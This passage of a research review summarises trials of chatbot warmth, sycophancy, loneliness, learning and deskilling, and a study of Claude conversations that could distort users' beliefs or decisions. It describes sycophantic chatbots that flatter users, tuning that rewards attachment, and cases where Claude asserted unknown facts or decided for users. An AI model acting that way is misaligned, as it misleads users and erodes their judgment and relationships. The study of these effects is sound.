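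The researchers also gave people the option of saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end, which took extra time. After a month, 44% did so. The odds were about twice as high as after a single conversation, which implies that roughly 28% of the single-conversation group said goodbye. Saying goodbye is a weak sign of attachment, since people are often polite to machines, but those who did it had reported much more separation distress than those who didn't (65.6 points compared with 35.9). In the pooled data, how often people said goodbye did not differ significantly between the warm and cold chatbots.

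Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their ratings of liking and wanting the chatbot had risen or fallen. Both rose in 45% of participants, both fell in 18%, and liking rose without wanting in 14%. The remaining 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a signal that dependence may be forming. Relationship-seeking chatbots produced one more case of this pattern for every 23 people exposed than relationship-avoiding chatbots did. Among people who had a relationship-seeking chatbot and also discussed emotional topics, there was one extra case for every 11 people.

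One in 23 is a difference of about 4 percentage points, from roughly 21% to 25%. Most people who showed the pattern would therefore have shown it with a cold chatbot too. The test was one-sided (p = 0.025), so a conventional two-sided test would have been borderline. The classification is based on the direction of change, so it can include people whose sadness rose slightly as their ratings slipped. The result is reasonable evidence that warmth encourages the pattern, but it doesn't mean that 23% of users were becoming clinically dependent.

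### No detectable change in health

Participants completed questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the month. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on either score. The 95% confidence interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so a large effect, good or bad, is unlikely.

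But participants had only two or three hours of conversation in total, and the trial can't show whether small effects would accumulate. If an effect of 0.05 standard deviations a month did accumulate, it would reach about 0.65 after a year of weekdays.

People felt better immediately after talking to the warmer chatbots, by about 2.5 points more than with the colder ones, but this benefit shrank over the month. After a month, people assigned to emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than people in the single-exposure trial, which led Kirk and colleagues to suggest a missed benefit rather than direct harm, although the comparison between trials wasn't randomised.

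In the toy model's terms, these results suggest that rho depends on the outcome. For this one trait, the doses people liked best also produced the most separation distress, so rho is positive for that part of dependence. For emotional and social health, rho is close to zero over a month.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that tuning on short-term preferences may explain why current models are so social and sycophantic. Their trial shows that such tuning would reward these traits, but nobody tuned a model on the participants' ratings. Developers also choose a chatbot's personality deliberately, which could be another cause. A direct test would train one copy of a model on first-session ratings and another on fourth-week ratings, then compare how relationship-seeking they became.

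### Agreeable and less agreeable chatbots over three weeks

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues on advice about conflicts did not settle whether the effects of flattery build up. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Ibrahim and colleagues, reports a longer trial. The researchers assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake, so that approval could do harm.

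All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o. For the neutral one, a model also removed validating language from each draft reply, because models tend to affirm the user even when they aren't instructed to take sides.

By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale, or 0.20 standard deviations), though they hadn't spent less time with others. Their preference for friends and family over the chatbot for personal advice was also weaker, by 0.37 points. Feeling understood by the chatbot didn't make them feel more understood by people, and their mood didn't differ from that of people using the other chatbots. The difference in social satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered it in advance as an exploratory measure rather than a main outcome, so the result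 needs to be replicated.

In a separate experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three chatbots without labels and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with 33% expected by chance. If the remaining choices were evenly split, then under the Bradley-Terry model people would prefer it to either of the others about 71% of the time. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful.

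Together, the two experiments come closer to measuring rho over weeks than any other trial here. One measured which style people choose, and the other measured what happens when people keep using it. They suggest a positive rho for sycophancy and dissatisfaction with other people. The link is indirect because different people took part in each experiment, and the styles came from instructions to the model rather than from tuning.

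### Whether people act on the advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had sought advice reported following it.

This figure probably overstates the effect of asking for personal advice, because 59.5% of the hobby group also reported following advice. The 16-point difference is a better estimate. People seemed no more reluctant to follow high-stakes advice, and more than 60% of those who received it reported following it. When the chatbot had access to users' personal details, the overall rate of following advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%.

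Following the advice gave people no more lasting benefit to wellbeing than chatting about hobbies. Right after the conversation, wellbeing was temporarily lower among people who had discussed a personal problem, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about it. Luettgau and colleagues filtered out harmful replies, which were rare, and did not compare models tuned in different ways. Their results therefore show that changes in a model's advice could affect people's lives, but not that preference tuning makes the advice worse.

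In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people received relationship advice on five consecutive days from one of three chatbots: one that remembered earlier conversations, one that had a summary of a personal questionnaire, or one with neither. Changes in how close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it came more from repeated exposure than from personalisation. In any study without a comparison group, growing closeness could therefore look like the effect of a particular feature when people are just getting used to the chatbot.

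### Heavy use in the MIT-OpenAI trial

People often cite *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that chatbots cause loneliness. In this trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

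The randomised conditions had no significant effects on any of these. An earlier version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, reported small advantages for the voice modes after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. That adjustment is risky because the modes affected usage. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Matching people on time therefore compares ordinary users of the engaging voice with unusually keen users of text, who may differ from them in many other ways.

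The much-cited result is a correlation. People who chose to use the chatbot more ended the month lonelier, less social and more dependent on it, regardless of condition. The associations were small, and the strongest was with dependence. Fang and colleagues adjusted for scores at the start of the study, which helps, but events during the month could still explain the correlation. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may be lonelier by the fourth and talk to the chatbot more, even if the chatbot has no effect.

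The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, loneliness and time with others both fell slightly over the four weeks, and the earlier version acknowledged that holidays or the season could explain this. Everyone used GPT-4o, so comparing heavy and light users reveals little about the effects of how developers tuned it. The engaging voice came closest to testing more appealing behaviour. People used it about 11% longer than the neutral voice, with no detectable harm after a month.

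### Replika and word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) included a group that did not use a chatbot. They assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants uploaded time-stamped screenshots as proof, and 155 completed the study.

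The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the study had a good chance of detecting only fairly large effects, of around 0.45 standard deviations before any adjustment for starting scores. It therefore can't rule out the small effects reported in larger trials.

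Four weeks after the trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had continued. Of the 65 people in each group who answered, 40 (62%) had kept playing word games and 14 (22%) had kept using Replika. At the follow-up, 26 (40%) were still playing and six (9%) were still using Replika. The word games were more habit-forming, but they are a demanding comparison because their makers publish a new puzzle every day and millions of people play them by choice. The researchers also assigned people to use Replika, and those people may be much less likely to form a habit than people who seek out a companion chatbot.

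The trial also suggests caution about users' own accounts of how a chatbot affects them. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it helped their relationships more, with a correlation of 0.71 by the last day. But seeing it as humanlike had no significant correlation with their scores on an 18-item questionnaire about social health. If a developer asked users whether a companion chatbot had improved their social lives, their answers might mostly reflect how humanlike the chatbot seemed.

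### Pleasant conversations and loneliness

A much larger trial found harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that 12,365 people took part and that those with a chatbot enjoyed the conversations. By the end, however, they were lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

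Fréget told Osmonbekov that a conversation with a chatbot may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving someone less inclined to go out or call a friend. This would fit with Kirk and colleagues' finding that people assigned to emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health. But an instruction to discuss one's personal life every day could encourage rumination even without a chatbot. Comparison with a control group that carried on as usual can't separate the two effects, though a group that wrote a diary would have helped to do so.

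A smaller trial did have such a group. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (University of British Columbia, 2026) describes how 296 first-year students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive chatbot or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. PsyPost reports that the chatbot did improve students' mood immediately after each session, much as texting a person did. A mood rating at the end of a session would therefore have missed the difference in loneliness that appeared over two weeks.

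Other experiments found that chatbots reduce loneliness. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, describes one in which a 15-minute conversation with an empathetic, upbeat chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person. A chatbot that was helpful but not empathetic produced a small reduction, and a useless one produced none. The more appealing style was also the more beneficial one, at least within 15 minutes. The benefit appeared again when people had such conversations daily for a week. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports small improvements in loneliness and sense of belonging among students using Flourish, an app built for wellbeing. These results are a reason not to assume that supportive chatbots make people lonelier, but results from a wellbeing app are a poor guide to the effects of ordinary assistants.

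### Two weeks without AI assistants

Most people who use chatbots already do so regularly, and researchers can study them by taking the chatbots away. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They paid half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked for ChatGPT messages sent from other devices.

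Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with one day without it (p = 0.03). This small effect would move an average participant from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. Participants also saw more people in person and felt more supported. Their emotional state, broader wellbeing and working hours did not change detectably.

This is surprising because 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues think AI assistants replace small occasions for contact with other people. During the two weeks, some participants asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT. About 8% of those who described changes in their social lives mentioned doing this.

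The trial has two main weaknesses. Participants knew what they had given up and may have expected to become more sociable. Also, 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, but only 74% of the one-day group did. An analysis that gave more weight to the kinds of people who tended to drop out produced similar results, but it can only correct for differences that the researchers measured.

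Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was slightly larger, at 0.16. The two-week group said they were using AI less, but the ChatGPT records that some of them shared showed no significant difference. People may have kept up the social contacts they had made, or the effect may be overstated because only about 70% of participants completed the follow-up.

If using AI assistants does displace contact with people, preference tuning may not be the cause. Any useful answer to a recipe question removes a reason to call a relative, so two useful answers do the same harm whichever one a rater prefers, unless one does something different, such as suggesting that the user call the relative.

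### Where the trials agree and clash

| Trial | What differed between the groups | Length | Social life and wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding chatbot | 4 weeks | No detectable difference |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Sycophantic or neutral chatbot | 3 weeks | Lower social satisfaction, same mood |
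| Fang and colleagues | Voice or text, and topic | 4 weeks | No detectable difference |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | 3 weeks | No detectable difference |
| UBC | Supportive chatbot or journal | 2 weeks | No difference in loneliness |
| Fréget and colleagues | Daily personal conversations or usual behaviour | 4 weeks | Lonelier, less satisfied, more depressed |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI | 2 weeks | Less lonely without AI, same broader wellbeing |

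Only the first three trials changed how the chatbot behaved, as tuning does. These changes had small or undetectable effects on people's social lives and wellbeing. The clearest signs of increased loneliness come from trials that changed whether or how much people used AI, so they are weak evidence about the effects of tuning.

Sample size probably explains some of the disagreement over loneliness. A trial as large as the French one has a good chance of detecting a difference of only 0.05 standard deviations, so the same harm could easily have gone undetected in the smaller Replika trial. Timing may explain more of it. The benefits that Knowledge at Wharton describes appeared within minutes or over a week, whereas the French participants had a month in which they could start spending less time with friends.

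The evidence on attachment is harder to reconcile. Kirk and colleagues found that warmth increased separation distress and the intention to seek AI companionship, while Fang and colleagues found that an engaging voice had no significant effect on emotional dependence. The steering vector produced a much stronger contrast than a change of voice, which could explain why the two studies differ. Most of the Replika users stopped using it once their study ended, which suggests that an intention reported on the last day may not last. Kirk and colleagues didn't check whether their participants went on to use companion chatbots.

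Results also differ on whether a chatbot's appeal fades. Over time, people became less engaged by relationship-seeking chatbots and felt less understood by them. People using the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood over the three weeks, and they continued to rate its conversations as more helpful than those with the neutral one. Simulated emotion may lose its appeal with repeated use more than agreement does. Asking for ratings a few weeks later might therefore correct some of the bias towards simulated affection, but it would probably do little to correct the bias towards flattery.

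## Trials of assisted work: skill and persistence

Skill is easier to test than loneliness or attachment, because researchers can let people work with a chatbot, then take it away and test them. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,222 US adults in three randomised experiments, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Two used fraction problems similar to the earlier example.

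### Fractions with GPT-5 in the sidebar

In the first experiment, 354 people did 12 practice problems, starting with 3/5 + 1/4 and building up to three-step calculations. About half of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the right answer. The rest worked alone. People in both groups could skip problems, and they saw the solution after a wrong answer. After the practice, the sidebar disappeared without warning and both groups did the same three problems unaided.

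The second experiment repeated this with 667 people and a better design. In the third, 201 people answered five practice questions, with or without GPT-5, and then three questions alone. The questions were about pairs of short texts from practice material for the SAT, a US college entrance exam. One pair gave opposing views on whether photo essays count as journalism.

| Experiment | Solved unaided, after AI help | Solved unaided, no AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI |
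|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result probably overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to remove people who couldn't do basic fractions. But people with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the control group lost far more of its weakest members. If everyone removed would have failed all three test problems, the two groups would have scored almost the same (54% without AI and 55% after using it). That assumption is extreme, but the exclusions could clearly account for a good part of the gap.

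The improved version started with three easy problems that everyone did without help, and the researchers used those to decide whom to exclude, removing about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The control group also had a sidebar, which showed worked examples they had already seen. It disappeared before the test, so both groups lost something. The gap in solving shrank to 6 points but remained significant (p = 0.019), while the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

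The problem (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5 appeared in both the practice and the test, so even this test partly measured practice on that one problem. The 6 points therefore aren't a pure measure of general skill with fractions, though the overlap isn't really a flaw, because the AI displaces practice.

### Who lost the most

After the improved version, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used it. 61% said they had mainly got answers directly, 27% said they had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% said they hadn't used it. On the test, those who got answers directly solved 65% of the problems, those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, and the non-users solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group. Those who got answers directly also skipped the most problems (13%).

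People chose how to use the AI, so these gaps partly reflect what kind of person made each choice. The best evidence is that the non-users beat the control group by 12 points even though both groups worked alone, presumably because keen or confident people were more likely to ignore the AI. All the groups had scored about the same on three easy problems at the start, but those scores are a poor measure of motivation.

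In the randomised comparison, having the AI lowered scores by an average of 6 points across the whole group. If it affected only the people who took answers from it, and not those who used it for hints, the first group lost about 10 points on average. That is close to the 12-point gap between them and the control group, so self-selection may not explain much of their low score. The assumption about people who used the AI for hints is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it.

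The evidence on persistence is weaker than the evidence on performance. Skipping rose significantly in two of the three experiments, one of which had the uneven exclusions. Payment didn't depend on correct answers, so participants earned nothing extra by persisting, and those who had just lost a helper may have been briefly annoyed. Liu and colleagues suggest two mechanisms that could have a longer effect. Quick answers may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that unaided work feels harder. People who never struggle may also fail to find out what they can do. The experiments tested neither mechanism, and the unaided problems came immediately after the practice, so the effect might not last until the next day.

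### The same model as answer-giver and as tutor

The AI in these experiments gave people whatever they asked for. To find out whether another style of help works better, researchers have to assign the style. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this in a trial with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. According to The Hechinger Report, a US education news site, the students went through four cycles of teaching, practice and testing in autumn 2023, each with a 90-minute practice session on a different mathematics topic.

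Some students practised with GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same GPT-4 model but had prompts, written with input from teachers, that steered it towards giving hints instead of solutions. The rest had only their notes and textbook. Everyone then took an exam without any of these resources.

Compared with students who had no AI, the GPT Base group did 48% better on the practice problems and 17% worse on the exam. The GPT Tutor group did 127% better in practice and about the same on the exam. Many students with GPT Base asked for solutions and copied them, while those with GPT Tutor more often asked for help or tried their own answer.

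This is the best evidence here that the style of a chatbot's replies affects what people learn. Both chatbots used the same model, with the same preference tuning, and changing the prompt removed nearly all the harm. A school or developer can apparently override a tuned model's default style with little effort. But the default still matters, because someone has to write the prompt and students have to keep using the version that has it.

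The practice scores also seem to be a poor basis for choosing between chatbots. GPT Tutor more than doubled them but did not improve exam results. Without the exam, both chatbots would have appeared to help.

### Programmers learning a new library

Adults learning on the job show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers completed two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of them had used it before. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code. Everyone could search the web and then took a quiz without AI.

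The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). They weren't significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The score gap was largest on debugging. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and had to work out the cause of each themselves.

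Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with a few questions, then handed everything over | 4 | 35% | 22 |
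| Kept asking it to check or fix code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The groups are tiny and people chose their own pattern, so the exact scores mean little. The groups in the first and fourth rows both received complete code, but the two people in the first row then asked questions until they understood it, so a full answer doesn't have to prevent learning.

### What remains weeks or months later

In these experiments the test came soon after the practice, but Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, waited 45 days. Barcaui gave 120 business students in Brazil two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation about artificial intelligence. Half could use ChatGPT, and Barcaui told the others not to use any AI assistant. On a later surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions, the students who had used ChatGPT got 57.5% right and the others 68.5%.

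The ChatGPT group also studied less, averaging 3.2 hours compared with 5.8. After adjusting for study time, Barcaui still found a difference of 6.5 percentage points. The adjusted figure is hard to interpret because saving time is one of the things ChatGPT does. The unadjusted difference of 11 points is a better estimate of the effect of giving students ChatGPT.

The trial has several weaknesses. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test. Each student prepared one topic, but the test covered all of them. There was no test right after the presentations, so the ChatGPT group may have learned less in the first place rather than forgotten more. Nobody checked whether the control group avoided AI. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, a quarter to a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. If that happened in Brazil, ChatGPT's true effect could be larger than measured.

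The evidence over longer periods is observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI-assisted practice were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among users on the rosters of two elite competitions. Elite programmers may use AI to practise harder rather than to avoid practice, or they may improve whatever tools they use. AI developers' own usage data wouldn't settle this because, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, such data record how people use the skills they have and reveal very little about whether they are forming new ones.

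### Endoscopists without their software

Losing a skill is different from never learning it. The most cited evidence for such a loss comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied software that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy. The software isn't a chatbot, so the study has no direct bearing on preference tuning.

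Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 and used it only on some days. The researchers looked at examinations that 19 very experienced doctors did without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after. The fall remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

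However, the two periods differed in other ways. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. The detection rates suggest that the patients may have changed. Such software usually raises detection, by about 8 percentage points across 20 randomised trials, but the Polish doctors using it found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients. This was lower than their rate without it a few months earlier, though not significantly so after adjustment. The pattern could arise because the doctors had lost some skill or because the later patients had fewer adenomas.

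A more recent trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with similar software. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of patients before the software was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. Their odds of finding one fell by an estimated 7%, with a confidence interval from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. The Polish estimate, a 31% fall, is outside that range.

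Less experienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the software. After it was removed, their adjusted rate was about the same as at the start, so they neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting. Both studies had few doctors, and they used different software and measures. But the Norwegian trial had a pre-planned comparison and a phase after the software was removed, so the case for deskilling among experienced endoscopists now looks fairly weak. There is even slight evidence that beginners benefit: *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, links early training with such software to better examinations later.

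### When AI tutoring helps

Some trials with chatbots have found clear gains in learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to practise algebra or statistics with no hints, hints written by human tutors or hints written by ChatGPT. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, although its gains did not differ significantly from those of the group with human hints.

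KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes an experiment with fewer than 200 undergraduates. The students learned more than twice as much with an AI tutor in their rooms as in their usual physics class, and in less time. Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan (2025), in *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes*, prompted GPT-4 to run interactive homework sessions for high-school students learning English, to provide the feedback and follow-up questions that homework often lacks.

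These trials differ from the harmful ones mostly in how much work the learner still has to do. A student who reads a hint must still finish the problem, and one who gets a follow-up question has to answer it. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about an AI mentor for disadvantaged students. The mentor was designed to focus on strategy and reflection and never supply answers, and it seemed to help students manage their own learning.

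Making help slightly costly might also protect learning. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people used AI more when access was cheaper, and those who asked for it did worse once they no longer had it. But people who found the puzzles hard probably asked more often, which may explain why they did worse.

Whether AI help benefits a learner also depends on the alternative. Liu and colleagues compared it with solving problems alone, which is a good way to improve at fractions for someone who can already do them a little. Someone who is completely stuck gets much less from working alone, and even a full worked solution could help them more. Students who used GPT Tutor, which gave hints, learned no more than those with a textbook, so hints don't guarantee gains.

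### Whether people choose the answer

There is little direct evidence on whether preference tuning favours full answers over guided help. None of these trials had raters or students compare the two for the same prompt, and none tuned a model on such comparisons.

What people ask for gives some indication of which replies they would prefer. Among the people in Liu and colleagues' second experiment who used the AI, 70% mainly took answers and 30% mainly took hints. If they had chosen between replies in the same proportions, a reward model would have learned to clearly favour full answers. But these adults had no reason to learn fractions and no reward for getting them right. By contrast, the programmers asked for explanations 79 times and for code 51 times, even though Shen and Tamkin had told them to finish as fast as they could. College students may be closer to the first group. Anthropic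 found that many of them were apparently using AI to get answers, according to FutureEd, a US education think tank.

Requests are also different from preferences between replies. Someone who types "answer?" wants the answer, and almost any rater would mark down a chatbot that replied with a hint. A model trained only to follow instructions, with no preference comparisons, would give the answer too. Preference tuning could matter more when a student pastes in a problem without saying what kind of help they want. In the CollabLLM example, a judge of immediate helpfulness preferred complete code to clarifying questions, which suggests that tuning would favour the answer in such cases. But that is only one example, and the judge was a model.

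It is also unclear whether users would notice the harm and rate the chatbot lower for it. According to The Hechinger Report, the Turkish students did not think that ChatGPT had made them learn less. Shen and Tamkin's AI group did report learning less than the control group, and some of them said they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. But they answered after the quiz, so this was hindsight feedback. Both groups enjoyed the tasks, so a question about enjoyment would not have revealed the difference. The Harvard students, by contrast, felt more engaged and motivated with the tutor that taught them more. In the toy model's terms, rho could well be negative for a good tutor compared with a lecture, and positive for a full answer compared with a hint.

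If tuning strongly affected learning, differently tuned chatbots might produce visibly different results. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between platforms or model versions. This is only weak evidence against a strong effect, because popular chatbots are tuned in similar ways and the studies used them for different tasks.

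The obvious alternative is to train models on learning results, but so far this has mostly been done with simulated students. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tutor, for example, learned to give away solutions when it was rewarded for the simulated student's success. The Turkish trial and the English homework sessions relied on prompts and did not train a model on students' exam results.

Researchers could cheaply apply the two-copy design of the shopping experiments to learning. They would train one copy of a chatbot on comparisons that people made during practice, and the other on which replies led to better unaided scores. Detecting a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, as in the second fractions experiment, would take about 400 people per group. If each participant were paid $3.40, as in the study by Liu and colleagues, the payments would total less than $3,000. If the difference were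 half as large, they would total about $11,000. Collecting the training data and retesting people a month later would add to the cost.

### Losing a skill or handing it over

People can reasonably hand some skills over to tools, as they have handed long division to calculators. Few sailors today can find their position from the stars, but GPS does this better and nearly always works, and most sailors don't need to know how to navigate by the stars to learn anything else.

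Liu and colleagues argue that fractions are different, because people who never master them will struggle with algebra. This is convincing for the Turkish students, who were still learning mathematics, but less so for Liu and colleagues' own participants, who were adults recruited online. Many of them may rarely need to divide fractions by hand.

Some skills remain useful because someone has to check the machine. Bastani and colleagues mention that the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot so they could still fly safely when it failed. Shen and Tamkin applied the same idea to programming. Their quiz tested the debugging, code reading and concepts that a programmer needs to supervise an AI. They left out code writing because an AI or a web search can easily fix forgotten syntax. Their result is therefore harder to dismiss as sensible delegation.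 It could still matter less if AI also takes over most of the checking, which seems quite possible.

It also matters who the loss affects. A business student who saves 2.6 hours of study and later scores 11 points lower on a surprise test may find that worthwhile, especially if they never cared about the subject. But the student would need to know about the loss to make that judgment, and the Turkish students didn't realise they were learning less. When an endoscopist loses skill, the loss affects the patient. If the software is always on, the patient depends on how well the doctor and software perform together, and the doctor's unaided performance matters mainly when the software fails or misses something.

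A loss of persistence is the hardest to defend as delegation, because hardly anyone would choose to give up more easily in general, even if they might choose to stop doing fractions. If quick answers lower people's willingness to struggle, the loss could spread to tasks they never meant to hand over. Liu and colleagues measured skipping only on the kind of problem the AI had just helped with, so their results can't show whether the loss spreads. A researcher could test this by taking away the fractions assistant and then giving people an unrelated puzzle, ideally the next day.

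## Ratings, reward models and updates in deployed assistants

Unlike the researchers who ran the trials, companies that run chatbots have millions of conversations that people started for their own reasons, many of them with ratings. But they rarely know how users fared afterwards. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used records from Anthropic's Claude to examine whether people approve of conversations that could leave them worse off.

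### Conversations that could mislead people or decide for them

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone's values are. The researchers therefore mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning the potential for a conversation to have one of these effects. Suppose a woman tells Claude that her boyfriend has been slow to answer messages. The three forms might look like this:

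- **Reality distortion potential:** Claude declares that he is having an affair, which it has no way of knowing.
- **Value judgment distortion potential:** she asks whether he is a bad partner, and Claude rules that he is toxic and she must leave.
- **Action distortion potential:** Claude writes the break-up message and tells her when to send it, and she sends it unchanged.

None of these is necessarily harmful. He may be having an affair, and she may have only wanted a draft. The definition also leaves out most skill loss, because Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill only if people need it to see their situation accurately or to judge and act by their own values. The student who can't add fractions usually wouldn't count.

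To estimate how common these conversations are, the researchers took 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two forms were rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% in software development.

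Transcripts showed that users had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted against their values, such as by sending a message that Claude wrote and regretting it. Both figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice has little reason to come back and report it.

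Severe reliance, in which people say they can't function without the chatbot, also appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations in the same data. Some of these users asked whether to shower or eat first. The researchers looked at each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell whether Claude had made anyone dependent or whether people who were already struggling had turned to it.

### How users rate them

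To measure users' opinions, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation. This was true of all three forms and consistently so across topics.

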